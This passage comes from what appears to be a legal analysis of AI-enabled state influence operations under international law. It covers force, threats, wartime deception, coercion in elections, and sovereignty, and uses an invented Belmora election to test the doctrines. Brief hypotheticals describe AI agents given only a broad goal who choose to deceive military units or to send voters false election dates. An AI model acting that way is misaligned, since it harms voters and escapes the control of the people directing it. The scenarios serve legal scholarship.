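The experts' exclusion covers only non-destructive operations meant solely to damage confidence. It does not protect a state whose messages lead to deaths.

Suppose a state's fake accounts spread AI-written claims that a minority has poisoned a town's water, with invented witnesses and pictures, and urge readers to burn the minority's homes. A mob kills twelve people. The argument that this is force starts from the Declaration's ban on instigating violent civil strife. The rioters chose to attack, but the contras also chose to fight, and the Court still held that arming the contras was force. In discussing armed attack, the Tallinn experts also agreed that all reasonably foreseeable consequences of an operation count, and most thought the attacker's intention irrelevant.

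On the other side, the United States gave the contras weapons and training, while the fake accounts gave the mob only a reason to riot. A chapter published by Cambridge University Press, *elements of use of force*, requires the physical effect to be "sufficiently direct". The accuser would also have to show that the posts, rather than old hatreds or a local agitator, caused the riot, and it is not clear that spontaneous mob violence is the kind of strife the Declaration's drafters had in mind. Lies that stir up general hatred are therefore unlikely to be force, though they may well break other rules. The case is much stronger if the state sends names, addresses and a time to an organised group that it knows to be armed. Even then it would be hard to call this an armed attack, since the Court held that supplying weapons was not one.

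A fabricated emergency order is more likely to count as force. A state might clone the voice of a civil protection chief and send villagers to shelter in a valley that it knows is about to flood. If forty of them drown, they died because they trusted the speaker, and no rioter or rebel chose to kill them. In 2012 the US State Department gave a cyber operation that opens a dam above a populated area as an example of force. If hacking the gates open is force, using a cloned voice to talk the dam's operator into opening them should be too.

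Most of the Tallinn experts judged armed attacks by their effects rather than their means, rejecting the main objection that the Charter is about armed force and a lie is not a weapon. Many of the governments that have published positions also look at effects. On that approach the flood order is force, and forty deaths might make it an armed attack. This argument remains untested. Brazil pointed out in 2021 that no state was generally understood to have claimed that a cyberattack of any kind had broken the ban on force.

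Influence operators can already forge official communications, as they did with the fake gendarmerie messages in the Central African Republic. Nothing suggests that those messages caused any deaths.

### A forged ultimatum

Article 2(4) covers threats of force as well as its use. The Tallinn experts consider a threat unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful, and say the threatening state must communicate it, openly or by implication. Finland adds that the threat must be precise and directed at another state. In Japan's view, a state normally makes a threat by showing that it intends to use force unless the other side accepts its demands. The Court set a high threshold in *Nicaragua*, where it was not satisfied that American military manoeuvres near the Nicaraguan border were a threat of force in the circumstances.

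Deepfakes fit these definitions badly. Suppose state A releases a fake video in which the president of state B gives state C 48 hours to surrender a province, and C mobilises its army. B has made no threat, because its president never said those words. A has shown no intention of using force itself. The video could start a war, yet probably neither A nor B has broken the ban on threats. A may have breached other duties to B and C.

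If C then attacks B, C will claim self-defence. The Tallinn experts would ask whether C had reasonable grounds, at the time, to believe that B was about to attack. A government that invades because of one unverified video would struggle to show that it had such grounds.

The result changes if a state forges evidence of its own plans. Its fake accounts might publish a "leaked" order for its army to invade if a neighbour elects a particular party. If the state wants the neighbour to believe the leak, it is making a threat that it can deny. The experts could not agree on whether a state breaks the rule if it plainly does not intend to carry out the threat.

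### Adding up small operations

A language model makes it easy to run hundreds of operations at once, so it matters whether the law assesses them together. In *Nicaragua* the Court considered whether cross-border raids into Honduras and Costa Rica could be an armed attack "singly or collectively", but had too little information to decide. The Tallinn experts agreed that a state may treat a series of incidents as one armed attack if the incidents are related, come from the same source or from sources acting together, and are grave enough in total. Lawyers call this the accumulation of events theory, or the pin-prick theory.

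Under this theory, ten forged evacuation orders that each killed three people could together count as one armed attack, but ten thousand posts about corrupt politicians could not, because none of the posts involves force. If volume alone were enough, every long-running propaganda campaign would eventually justify a war.

Posts can matter more when they support a military operation. Germany assesses a cyber operation that forms part of a wider physical attack as one component of that attack. If false reports of a chemical leak empty a border town an hour before the tanks arrive, they are part of the invasion. The reports are still not force by themselves, but assessing them separately would be artificial.

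### What difference the American view makes

The American view that any illegal use of force permits self-defence is a minority one, and CCDCOE's *Self defence* calls it an "outlier position". The American statement of 2021 accordingly writes "use of force / armed attack" as if the terms were interchangeable. France, Norway and Finland distinguish them. Finland argues that the Charter exists to prevent escalation, and that a lower threshold for self-defence would permit more armed responses. The usual reply is that a gap between force and armed attack rewards states that carry out a series of small attacks. A count of governments on either side shows little, because few have stated a position. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) reports that only 37 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace by October 2026.

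The disagreement matters less for influence campaigns than it seems. The banking scare is not force, so it gives no right of self-defence on either view. If a forged order injures a handful of people, the United States could claim self-defence, while a state that follows the majority might have to rely on countermeasures without force. Even then the difference may be small, because the 2013 Tallinn experts agreed that any use of force that injures or kills people is grave enough to be an armed attack, though they admitted that the law does not fix the point at which the harm becomes too slight.

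On both views, self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. Bombing the building where the forgers work would be hard to justify as necessary once everyone had learned that the order was false.

### Once an armed conflict exists

An influence campaign cannot by itself start an armed conflict in the legal sense. Once states are fighting, the law of armed conflict applies to what they do to each other. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) expressly permits ruses of war, including misinformation. A commander may invent troop movements, imitate enemy radio traffic or flood social media with false reports of where an attack will come. Propaganda urging the enemy's soldiers to desert, or its public to turn against the war, is generally lawful too. A campaign aimed at an enemy's population, like the one timed to the June 2025 strike on Tehran's Evin prison, therefore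 needs testing against these rules as well as the peacetime ones.

A state at war does not have this latitude when it aims its campaign at a country outside the war, because the peacetime rules on intervention and sovereignty still protect that country's public.

Deception becomes unlawful when it abuses protections that the law provides. The Protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading him to believe that the law protects him, or obliges him to protect others, and then betraying that trust. Faking a troop movement is a lawful ruse, but it is perfidy to fake a Red Cross message promising wounded soldiers safe passage and then shoot them when they come out.

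The Protocol also forbids acts or threats of violence whose main purpose is to spread terror among civilians. If an army texts a city's residents that it will bomb their homes at midnight, only to frighten them, it probably breaks this rule even if no aircraft takes off. A genuine warning to leave a military target has a different purpose, and the law often requires it. The Tallinn Manual concludes that false tweets about a deadly epidemic, however frightening, do not break the rule because they are neither an attack nor a threat of one.

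Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and writing wartime propaganda does not normally count. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) sets out the Red Cross guidance on what direct participation means. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military or to cause death, injury or destruction. It must cause that harm in "one causal step" or be an integral part of a particular operation that does, and its purpose must be to help one side against another. A contractor who writes patriotic posts does not meet this test, but one who sends an enemy unit forged orders that lead it into an ambush probably does.

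Saito and colleagues argue that the test breaks down when a civilian gives a group of AI agents only a broad goal and the agents choose how to cause the harm. Because no person makes the later decisions, the guidance would treat the launch as indirect participation, much like designing a weapon. They write about hacking, but the same problem would arise if agents chose which units to deceive and how.

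### The CIA's manual

A state can also break the law of armed conflict by encouraging others to commit war crimes, and *Nicaragua* contains a precedent about written material. In 1983 the CIA supplied the FDN, a contra force, with a Spanish manual called *Psychological Operations in Guerrilla Warfare*. Much of it was about winning over the population, and it warned against indiscriminate violence, but it also advised the contras to "neutralize" judges, police and security officials in front of a gathered crowd that would help accuse them. It also discussed shooting people who tried to leave a town, hiring professional criminals for unspecified "jobs", and provoking deaths at demonstrations to create martyrs.

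The contras' spokesman, Edgar Chamorro, testified that he had some of the worst pages torn out of about 2,000 copies of the CIA's manual and replaced. A committee of Congress later blamed negligence, and found that hardly anyone at the CIA except the author had paid the manual much attention. The Court still held, by fourteen votes to one, that the United States had encouraged acts contrary to the general principles of humanitarian law.

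The Court relied on the duty in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions to "respect" the Conventions and "ensure respect" for them. It treated this as a general principle that also forbids a state from encouraging fighters to break the Conventions. It then considered whether the contras were likely to do so. American officials already knew of allegations that the contras were killing civilians. The CIA had claimed that it wrote the manual to moderate their behaviour, and the Court took this as evidence that the agency knew about the problem.

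The Court reached this finding without attributing the contras' killings to the United States or linking the manual to a particular death. This makes the precedent useful where the effects of a message are hard to prove, because the state is responsible for its own text and for giving it to people who were likely to act on it. Attribution still requires solid evidence. The Court disregarded a second booklet, an illustrated sabotage guide, because only newspaper reports connected it to the CIA.

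The finding covers only advice to commit serious violations, given to fighters in an existing armed conflict, and does not make propaganda unlawful in peacetime. The Court judged the manual by particular passages and accepted that most of its military content did not conflict with humanitarian law. If the same approach were applied to a long document that a state generated with a language model, a few paragraphs on killing officials could put the state in breach even if the rest were about leaflets. A low-level contract employee reportedly wrote the manual for the CIA, and a state that used a model to draft one would have no better excuse.

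## Step three: is it prohibited intervention?

A campaign that involves no force can still be a prohibited intervention. In paragraph 205 of *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice held that a prohibited intervention must bear on a matter that each state may decide freely and must use "methods of coercion" to influence that choice. The Court called coercion the "very essence" of prohibited intervention but did not define it.

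The Court's examples of coercion help only a little. It counted force as coercion, and also support for armed groups, including the money the United States gave the contras. It did not regard the American embargo and cuts in aid as a breach, but gave no reasons. The judgment does not cover a foreign state's attempts to change how people vote.

### Elections and the reserved domain

A state's reserved domain consists of the matters it may decide freely, such as its political system and foreign policy. *Hacking the Domaine Réservé* (Ossoff, 2021) traces the term to a 1923 opinion of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. The opinion defined these matters as those that international law does not, in principle, regulate. Under that definition, the domain shrinks with every new treaty. *Disinformation Online and the Principle of Non-Intervention*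 (Czepulonis, 2025) argues that the non-intervention rule should protect whatever choice the law still leaves to a state, even on a matter that treaties partly govern.

Some matters are no longer for a state alone to decide. When Canada posted a call for Saudi Arabia to release the blogger Raif Badawi and his sister, the Saudi government treated the post as interference and suspended trade agreements and flights. Czepulonis considers the post lawful because criticism is not coercion and because a state is not free to decide whether to respect human rights.

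Elections clearly fall within a state's reserved domain. Human rights treaties require them to be genuine, but no treaty decides who should win. *Suitability of the Principle of Non-Intervention to Regulate Cyber Information Operations* (Lipovský, 2024) places the holding of elections at the core of the domain. An influence campaign can intrude on it even if it addresses only voters. The Tallinn experts thought it enough that an act is designed to undermine the state's authority over the matter, even if it touches no state infrastructure. Ossoff suggests that online disinformation might fall outside the domain because telecommunications treaties partly govern the internet. But the protected matter is the election, regardless of how the message reaches voters.

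Energy policy and public health are also largely for each state to decide, so campaigns about data centres or vaccines can meet the first element. Most of the dispute is about coercion, which lawyers interpret in four main ways.

### Pressure on a government

On the oldest reading, one state coerces another by making a demand and threatening harm if the other refuses. Czepulonis follows the international lawyer Marko Milanovic in calling this the extortion model. Wheatley (2019), in *Regulating the Frontiers of Hybrid-Warfare*, compares it to a gunman who says "your money or your life", leaving the victim a choice with only one tolerable option. In 2017 Saudi Arabia and its allies banned Qatari flights, disrupted Qatar's trade and presented it with thirteen demands, including the closure of the broadcaster Al Jazeera. Lawyers can argue about whether the pressure was strong enough, but it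 fit the extortion model.

This reading is close to the text of the Friendly Relations Declaration, which forbids coercing a state to obtain "the subordination of the exercise of its sovereign rights". It also explains why diplomacy is lawful, since an ambassador who argues for a policy leaves the government free to refuse. How much pressure is too much depends on the target. Maziar Jamnejad and Michael Wood, whom Czepulonis quotes, would not count pressure as prohibited intervention if the state could reasonably resist it. By that standard, a threat to suspend trade is much more serious for a country that does 30% of its trade with the threatening state than for one that does 1%.

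Influence campaigns rarely take this form. A state could tell a government to lift sanctions or face a flood of fake stories before the next election, but Czepulonis points out that the warning would let the government prepare the public. Blackmail is more practical. A state can privately threaten to publish stolen emails, or a convincing deepfake, unless a minister changes a policy.

The main objection is that this reading can miss secret operations. Wheatley imagines a state that hacks another country's election commission so that it declares the wrong candidate the winner. Nobody in the target country knows, so nobody gives in to a threat, and on this reading there is no coercion. It seems absurd that a state could break the rule by demanding a different election result but not by secretly producing one.

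One reply is to define coercion as making a state do something it would not do voluntarily, whether or not it feels any pressure. Ossoff thinks altering the vote count meets this definition, because the result replaces the choice the state would have made. This definition solves the problem, but it no longer requires a threat, which is what distinguished the reading.

### Taking control away

Milanovic's second model, which Czepulonis also adopts, covers secret operations. Under this model, a state coerces another when it takes away the other's control over a matter in its reserved domain, even if it makes no demand and the target does not know what has happened. Wheatley reaches a similar result by comparing the hacked commission to a victim who makes no decision because a gunman presses the victim's finger onto a phone to unlock a bank account.

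The argument for this reading is that the rule exists to keep certain choices free, and a state that can no longer count its own votes has lost that freedom whether or not anyone threatened it. The reading also explains why paying rebels is intervention even if the state paying them asks the government for nothing. According to Czepulonis, none of the governments that discuss disinformation in their national positions mentions a demand or a threat, which suggests that they too have something like loss of control in mind.

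The hard question is what a state is entitled to control. Counting votes is an obvious example. Czepulonis goes further and argues that the electorate loses control of its political path if disinformation changes enough minds to influence the result significantly. But the state has still held the election and counted the votes correctly. Ossoff notes that if a state is entitled to total control over its electoral process, even accurate information from abroad infringes it. Such a rule would suit governments that censor the internet.

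A narrower version avoids this result by protecting the things a state itself does in an election, such as registering voters, telling them when to vote, running polling stations and counting ballots. In a democracy the government does not control what voters think, so a foreign state cannot take that control away from it. The drawback is that most lies about candidates fall outside the rule.

Public health is a harder case for the narrow version. Czepulonis argues that false stories about vaccines can deprive a state of control over its response to an epidemic, even if they persuade only part of the population. Patients make up their own minds, as voters do, but the state runs the vaccination programme, and the programme fails if too many people stay away. A campaign that wrecks it arguably takes control from the state in a way that making a minister unpopular does not.

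### Deceiving the voters

Other lawyers look for coercion in the effect on voters. Michael Schmitt, who edited the *Tallinn Manual*, argued that the Russian troll accounts of 2016 deprived Americans of their freedom of choice, because people who did not know that a foreign power was manipulating them could not fairly evaluate what they read. Lipovský adds that voters can allow for a foreign government's motives when they know it sent the message, but not when they think it came from a neighbour with a right to take part in the election. Czepulonis adds that hiding the source and falsifying the content are separate deceptions, and that the assessment should take into account whether each is present.

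Jens David Ohlin, an American international lawyer quoted by Lipovský, says that "deception is not the same thing as coercion." In *Did Russian Cyber Interference in the 2016 Election Violate International Law?* (2017), Ohlin found that none of the standard categories of illegal intervention clearly fitted the Russian operation, because it may have lacked coercion. A person who buys a bad car because of a dishonest advertisement has been cheated but not forced to buy it. Domestic parties also lie and sometimes run anonymous accounts, and nobody concludes that voters had no choice.

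Wheatley's view lies between these positions. He imagines an intelligence agency that publishes a fake video of a socially conservative president committing unlawful sexual acts, to reduce his support before an election. Wheatley considers this immoral manipulation but not coercion, because the voters still decide. He would call it coercion only if a sustained campaign aimed to destroy the population's capacity for meaningful choice and leave it with one predetermined option.

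His model is psychological abuse within a couple, which England and Wales made a crime in 2015. The offence requires repeated behaviour, and government guidance describes a pattern over time. Wheatley similarly compares some Russian campaigns to "gaslighting", in which an abuser makes a victim doubt her own sanity until she does what he wants.

The comparison is strained because an abuser can isolate one victim, whereas voters have neighbours, newspapers and rival parties to consult. Wheatley accepts that an outside power can hardly control the information available in an open country, although he thinks social media makes such control more possible. But his test depends on the state's objective, so a state could break the rule by attempting something it had little chance of achieving.

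International law has an older and firmer rule against calls to revolt. The Friendly Relations Declaration forbids states from inciting the violent overthrow of another state's regime, and Wheatley notes that this is unlawful whether or not anyone rises up. A campaign urging people to storm parliament can therefore be a prohibited intervention even if one urging them to vote the government out is not.

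### Scale and concealment

Lipovský would replace much of this argument with a broader test based on an operation's scale and reach, rather than the methods Ohlin looks at. The test would distinguish coercion from ordinary propaganda by whether the source is hidden. Steven Barela, another lawyer, has also proposed judging operations by scale and reach. This approach is attractive in practice because thousands of fake citizens can distort an election more than a clumsy threat that the government ignores, and because investigators can measure reach more easily than they can find out what voters were thinking.

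A broad test could also prohibit much of what governments normally do. Before the 2016 Brexit referendum, President Obama warned British voters that if they left the European Union their country would be at the "back of the queue" for an American trade deal. Wheatley has no doubt this was interference, since a foreign leader was trying to influence a domestic vote, and the warning reached a very large audience. Radio Free Europe, which the United States set up to broadcast to people under communist governments, also had a large audience and a clear political purpose.

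Support for democracy groups raises the same problem. Willmer (2023) notes in *Does Digitalization Reshape the Principle of Non-Intervention?* that some states regard "democracy promotion" as unlawful intervention and have passed laws against foreign funding of civil society groups. Authoritarian governments have often relied on the non-intervention rule to fend off criticism. In 1981 Western states voted against a General Assembly declaration on intervention because they opposed making it unlawful to spread false or distorted news. Willmer says some of them now seem to accept that certain disinformation campaigns can violate the rule.

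Lipovský's requirement of concealment resolves part of the objection. Obama spoke in his own name, so his warning would remain lawful however many people heard it, and so would open foreign broadcasting. Ossoff adds that long practice, including that of China and Russia through their state media, supports the lawfulness of such broadcasting.

A test of scale and concealment does not exempt every democracy programme. The CIA secretly funded Radio Free Europe for its first two decades. Today a government may hide a grant to election monitors because the recipients could otherwise go to prison. That programme is covert, aims to affect an election and may reach millions of people. Its defenders can reply that real citizens do the monitoring and speak for themselves, while fake accounts only pretend to be citizens. This is a good distinction, but it depends on who is speaking, which is not part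 of that test.

Lipovský presents his test as a set of recommendations to governments, does not claim that it is already law, and accepts that state practice has yet to confirm it. A target state that took countermeasures based on the broad test alone would run a serious legal risk.

### Intention and failed attempts

Most of the Tallinn experts thought that coercion must be intentional, and several governments agree. In *Nicaragua* the Court found it enough that the United States had supported the contras in order to coerce the Nicaraguan government on matters that government was free to decide. The Court did not need to decide whether the United States wanted to overthrow it. Wheatley suggests asking what a reasonable observer would conclude about a state's objective from its behaviour, so intent could be shown without a written plan.

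A language model's mistake could cause the same harm as a deliberate operation. A ministry might ask a model to write reminders to vote, and the model might give the wrong date. If thousands of people stay at home as a result, the ministry has caused serious damage without intending to coerce anyone. If officials learn of the error and keep sending the messages, an observer could reasonably infer that they now intend the harm. The case is less clear if officials tell a group of AI agents only to make sure that a candidate loses, and the agents choose to send out false dates. The officials wanted to determine the outcome of the election, which supports a finding of intention, but they may not have foreseen the method.

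An intervention does not have to succeed to be prohibited. The Court never considered whether American pressure had changed Nicaragua's policies, and Wheatley, Czepulonis and Lipovský all conclude that an attempt is enough. Otherwise, as Lipovský points out, the rule would not protect a state that made great sacrifices to resist coercion.

Ossoff is therefore too strict when he says that, on the narrow reading, the United States would have to prove that Americans would not have elected Donald Trump without Russian interference. The passage of the *Tallinn Manual* he relies on requires only that an act have "the potential for compelling" the target state. This matters in practice because investigators can almost never prove how an influence campaign affected an election result.

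An operation's potential effect is easier to show in some cases than in others. If security staff stop hackers on their way into a counting system, it is clear what would have happened next. It is much harder to say what effect a fabricated scandal seen by 57 people might have had. Czepulonis would require a reasonably high probability of harm, and concedes that this may be hard to show for a disinformation campaign that failed.

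### Does AI change the test?

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Disinformation and International Law*, Benincasa (2023) argues that governments wrote their positions with bots and targeted advertising in mind, before AI could also automate the content. He thinks AI makes disinformation operations cheaper and also changes who runs them and what they produce. He wants democratic states to say which foreign disinformation operations they regard as coercive, so that they can recognise a breach and respond together.

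None of this changes the elements of the rule, which are the same whatever tool a state uses. Under the broad test, a larger volume of posts matters if it reaches more people, and often it does not. If control means running an election, the target state keeps it whether it faces a hundred persuasive posts or a million. However, a state that can produce a million posts may be able to make a more credible threat, or come closer to creating the single dominant story that worries Wheatley.

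Ó Fathaigh, Dobber and colleagues (2021), in *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors*, are concerned that personal targeting makes the hidden subversion of a person's decisions more effective and efficient. That is a difference of degree, and tailoring arguments to individuals added little in the British persuasion experiments. But targeting also hides messages from everyone except the recipient, so a false story sent in a private chat may never get the correction that one in a newspaper would invite. This gives some support to the view that deception can defeat free choice.

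A foreign state's chatbot might come closest to Wheatley's coercive campaign if it talked to the same lonely voters every day for a year, hid its sponsor and taught them to distrust their friends and every newspaper. Even then, the state would have to do this to enough voters to undermine the choice of the whole electorate.

### One election, five operations

An invented election shows where the readings lead to different results. Five million people in Belmora will vote for one of two presidential candidates, Castell or Duarte. Without interference, Castell would win by 15,000 votes, or 0.3% of the total. The neighbouring state of Arland wants Duarte to win because Castell plans to join a rival alliance. Investigators have proved that Arland's information ministry is responsible for any interference, so the only remaining question is how to classify it.

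The ministry might do any of five things:

- Arland's state television broadcasts nightly attacks on Castell under its own name.
- The ministry runs 20,000 AI personas that pose as Belmoran citizens. They make arguments against Castell that many real Belmorans share, and the only lie is about who is speaking.
- The ministry releases a fabricated video of Castell taking a bribe, and three million voters see it.
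- The ministry sends text messages in the election commission's name to 400,000 Castell supporters, telling them that the vote will take place a day later than it really will.
- Hackers working for the ministry switch 8,000 votes from Castell to Duarte in the counting system, which makes Duarte the winner by 1,000.

| Operation | Pressure on the government | Loss of control | Deception of voters | Scale and concealment |
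|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open state broadcasts | No | No | No, because voters know the source | No, because the source is open |
| Covert AI personas arguing real views | No | No | Yes on Schmitt's argument; no on Wheatley's | Yes, if they reach many voters |
| Fabricated scandal | No | No, if control means running the election; possibly yes on Czepulonis's wider view | Yes on Schmitt's argument; on Wheatley's, only within a sustained campaign | Yes |
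| False voting dates | No, unless an involuntary result is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Altered vote counts | No, unless an involuntary result is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The broadcasts are lawful on all four readings. Some governments use wording broad enough to cover them, but Ossoff thinks state practice defeats the claim that they are unlawful.

The readings diverge on the personas and the scandal. Both operations break the rule if deceiving voters about the speaker is coercion, but neither does if control means running the election. The personas are the weaker case for coercion, because voters heard arguments they could judge on their merits, and only one of the two deceptions that Czepulonis describes was present. The scandal involves both. If the video appears the night before the vote, Castell has no time to answer it, but the voters who abandon her are still making their own choice.

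The false dates are different because they don't change the recipients' minds. The recipients still want to vote for Castell but miss the chance. Wheatley treats deleting names from the electoral roll as coercion, and the messages have much the same result. An opponent could say that a careful voter would check the date, whereas a voter whose name has been deleted can't fix that by being careful. But people are entitled to believe what looks like an official notice, and Arland intruded on one of the state's own functions by impersonating the commission.

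Targeting could decide this election. If all 400,000 recipients would otherwise have voted for Castell, Duarte wins once more than 15,000 of them (3.75%) stay at home. If the ministry had picked 400,000 voters at random, Castell's supporters among them would have outnumbered Duarte's by only about 1,200, so Castell would still have won by about 13,800 votes even if none of the 400,000 had voted.

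Whether there was an intervention therefore does not depend on targeting, even though targeting decides who wins. In the random version, Arland still tries to stop 400,000 people from voting and prevents Belmora from holding the election it had organised. The number of recipients does matter, since forty messages would probably be too few to count as coercion of a state.

The altered count is the clearest breach, and only the strict version of the pressure reading doesn't treat it as one. Wheatley considers the size of such a hack irrelevant. Even if the hackers had switched only 5,000 votes and Castell had still won by 5,000, Arland would have broken the rule by trying to choose the winner.

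Of the four readings, the narrow form of loss of control fits existing law best. It prohibits secret vote-tampering, which the governments that have spoken on the subject condemn, but not the open persuasion they practise themselves. On that reading, the false dates and the altered count are prohibited interventions, while the broadcasts, the personas and probably the scandal are not. Those three may still breach sovereignty or voters' right to self-determination.

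Pressure is also a separate way to break the rule, and it can make an open broadcast unlawful. Arland's television might announce that Arland will cut off the gas that heats most of Belmora's homes in winter if Castell wins. Obama was just as open in London, but he warned of a delay to a trade deal that Britain did not yet have, while Belmora's voters would be choosing a president under the threat of losing their heating.

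## Step four: does it breach sovereignty or another duty?

Arland's 20,000 personas probably fall short of coercion, as most influence campaigns do, but they may still break a rule that does not require it. The main rule to consider is sovereignty, a state's exclusive authority over its territory and its own government. A campaign might also violate a people's right to self-determination or the human rights of the people it targets. The state whose territory it uses may have a duty to stop it.

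### Is sovereignty a rule?

All governments accept that states are sovereign, but they disagree about whether violating another state's sovereignty by itself breaks international law. If sovereignty is a rule, an operation that uses no force and coerces nobody can still be unlawful, and the target can respond with countermeasures. If it is only a principle, it is the reason the law bans force and intervention, but it adds no ban of its own.

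Britain takes the second view for cyber operations. Wright (2018), in *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century*, a speech he gave as Attorney General, called sovereignty fundamental but could not derive from it any ban on cyber activity beyond the ban on intervention. "There is no such rule as a matter of current international law," he said. The UK government's *Application of international law to states’ conduct in cyberspace* (2021) argues that a prohibition needs a clear basis in a treaty or in custom, and that the general idea of sovereignty is too vague to provide one. The UK government's *International Law in Future Frontiers*, a 2022 speech by a later Attorney General, relies on the non-intervention rule to protect a state's sovereign powers.

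The American position is more guarded. Visek traces it to a 2016 speech by Brian Egan, then the State Department's chief lawyer. Egan said that a remote operation on computers in another country is not unlawful in itself, particularly if it has little or no effect there, but that some operations below the threshold of force could be unlawful. Ney (2020), in *DOD General Counsel Remarks at U.S. Cyber Command Legal Conference*, moved closer to the British position, finding too little consistent state practice to conclude that customary law generally forbids such operations. The American text in the United Nations' *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021) returned to Egan's position. The United States has therefore neither denied the rule nor said what would break it, which suits a government that both runs cyber operations and is a target of them.

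France, the Netherlands, Germany and Canada treat sovereignty as a binding rule, and Pijpers says the European Union and the African Union do too. They set different thresholds for a breach. In a 2019 paper, the French defence ministry said that any unauthorised entry into French systems, or any effect on French territory by digital means, may be a breach. Germany and Canada exclude negligible effects.

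The best evidence for a rule against violating sovereignty comes from cases about ships and aircraft. In *Corfu Channel*, the World Court held Albania responsible for mine damage to British warships, but also held that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping the strait for mines three weeks later without permission. In *Nicaragua*, it found that American flights over the country violated its sovereignty, though Smulders (2026), in *International law and the challenge of disinformation*, points out that the flights were neither force nor intervention.

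Sceptics reply that we can learn little about computers from physical entry into a country. *Defend Forward and Sovereignty*, published by the American national security law site Lawfare, finds the Tallinn Manual's ban on violating sovereignty banal on its face. Everyone agrees that a cyber operation can break the rules on force and intervention, which rest on sovereignty. The dispute is over whether sovereignty forbids anything more. *Respect for Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Schmitt and Vihul, 2017) describes how lawyers at the US Defense Department came to see sovereignty as a "baseline principle" underneath the binding rules. States also hack each other constantly and seldom call it illegal.

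That silence is weak evidence, since governments have other reasons to keep quiet about spying. Governments have also agreed that existing international law applies online, so those who want an exception should have to justify it. The view that sovereignty is a rule has stronger arguments and more government support, but its supporters have not settled what the rule forbids on a network.

### Territory and governmental functions

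Under the 2017 *Tallinn Manual*, a state can breach another's sovereignty by causing, on its territory, injury, physical damage or a loss of function that requires repairing or replacing equipment, or through operations by agents who are physically in the country without its consent.

The other way to breach sovereignty is to interfere with or usurp an "inherently governmental function". There is no agreed list of these functions, but they belong to the state alone and include holding elections, collecting taxes, enforcing the law, conducting diplomacy and managing a crisis. Commercial activity does not qualify even if a ministry carries it out, and a governmental function is still protected when a private contractor performs it. Interfering means hampering the work, while usurping means doing it in the state's place. Pijpers's example of usurpation is the Israeli agents who abducted Adolf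 Eichmann from Argentina in 1960 to put him on trial in Jerusalem. Neither interference nor usurpation requires physical damage.

Posts alone rarely affect territory. Smulders rejects treating every foreign message as an intrusion just because it travels over cables in the target country, since that would cover legitimate communication too. There are two exceptions. If Russian officials painted the more than 250 Stars of David that appeared on buildings in France, Pijpers would call that a breach of French territory, no matter how few people saw them. Smulders also quotes Henning Lahmann, another international lawyer, who considers a country's territory violated if a false story persuades people to take a harmful substance as medicine and they fall seriously ill or die. The accuser would still have to prove that the story caused the harm.

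Posts do not usually interfere with governmental functions either. The Tallinn experts thought that propaganda generally does not violate sovereignty, and Schmitt supports this view by noting that states have often spread true and false propaganda during foreign elections. CCDCOE's *Scenario 01*, which applies the law to a fictional election, reaches the same result for false stories about candidates and for adverts that disguise their sponsor. The state's function is to hold the election, and it can still do that when voters are badly informed.

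Smulders proposes that the law adopt a different test. She asks which governmental function a false story targets, whether it is aimed at the general public or at officials, and how its timing and scale add to its effect. She would never treat a single story as a breach. She does not require intent, but she counts signs of it as evidence, such as efforts to hide the sponsor or a match between the stories and the sending state's official policy. Arland's fabricated bribery video probably does not breach sovereignty under existing law, but it might under her test if it was part of a long campaign before the vote.

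**Messages that impersonate an election authority** are a much clearer breach, because telling people when to vote is part of holding an election, and interfering with that function is enough. The messages might also be called usurpation, since Arland speaks as the commission, but Smulders thinks disinformation is unlikely to usurp a function, and Arland gains no power to change the election date.

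Sovereignty matters most here when the operation is small. Forty false messages are probably too few to coerce a state, but they still interfere with the vote. However, Germany or Canada might dismiss them as negligible. Similarly, CCDCOE treats an attack that blocks or defaces an election commission's website as a breach only if the site is essential to the vote.

**A flood of AI requests** can stop an office from working even if it persuades nobody. Suppose Belmora's tax office has 200 clerks who can each answer 30 letters a day, or 6,000 in total. Arland's ministry uses a language model to write 360,000 letters from invented taxpayers, each with a different name, grievance and set of figures. Answering them would take the whole office 60 working days. Clerks could recognise and discard copies of a form letter, but a model can make every letter different at almost no cost.

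The territorial test probably does not cover this, because the computers work normally and every letter arrives through the public form. But tax collection is a governmental function, and Arland has nearly stopped it. On the German reading, this is probably a breach of sovereignty. On the British reading, Belmora would have to show coercion, which is difficult if Arland only wanted to cause trouble. The same flood of letters aimed at the complaints desk of a state-owned railway would not count as interference with a governmental function, because running trains for paying passengers is a commercial activity.

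The answer is less clear if the office keeps working but considers messages from invented people. The plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi included complaints to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents. It would matter to Smulders that the audience was politicians. Existing law probably does not treat the complaints as interference, since politicians can ignore them.

### Self-determination

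Sovereignty belongs to the state, but Article 1 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, gives all peoples the right to "freely determine their political status". The treaty's parties must respect that right, and the World Court regards the duty as one that each state owes to all the others.

Ohlin turned to self-determination after doubting that Russia had coerced anyone in 2016. He argues that an election is how a people makes a decision together, and only members of that people may take part. Foreign agents who pose as citizens break that rule, even if their arguments are true or they change no votes. This theory fits the personas in Belmora better than any other legal theory does. Under it, President Obama's open warning about Brexit was lawful. Ohlin would expose foreign speech as foreign rather than suppress it.

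Nicholas Tsagourias, another international lawyer, uses self-determination to reinterpret the ban on intervention. He argues that a government's authority comes from its people, so the ban should also protect the process by which they form their will. On this reading, a foreign state that manipulates the process takes control of something the ban protects. An advantage of his approach is that every government already accepts the ban, but lawyers would still have to settle how much manipulation amounts to control, and they already disagree about this for coercion.

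Little practice supports either argument. Courts have applied self-determination mainly to colonies and occupied territories, such as Namibia, Western Sahara and the Palestinian territories, and governments that complain about election interference seldom invoke it. Neither theory has a settled threshold. If pretending to be a citizen is enough to violate a people's rights, then one official with one fake account does so, which seems disproportionate. The membership idea also fits poorly with foreign residents and exiles, who may have as much at stake in an election as citizens do.

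### The rights of the people who read the messages

The same covenant protects individuals. Three of its articles bear on influence campaigns.

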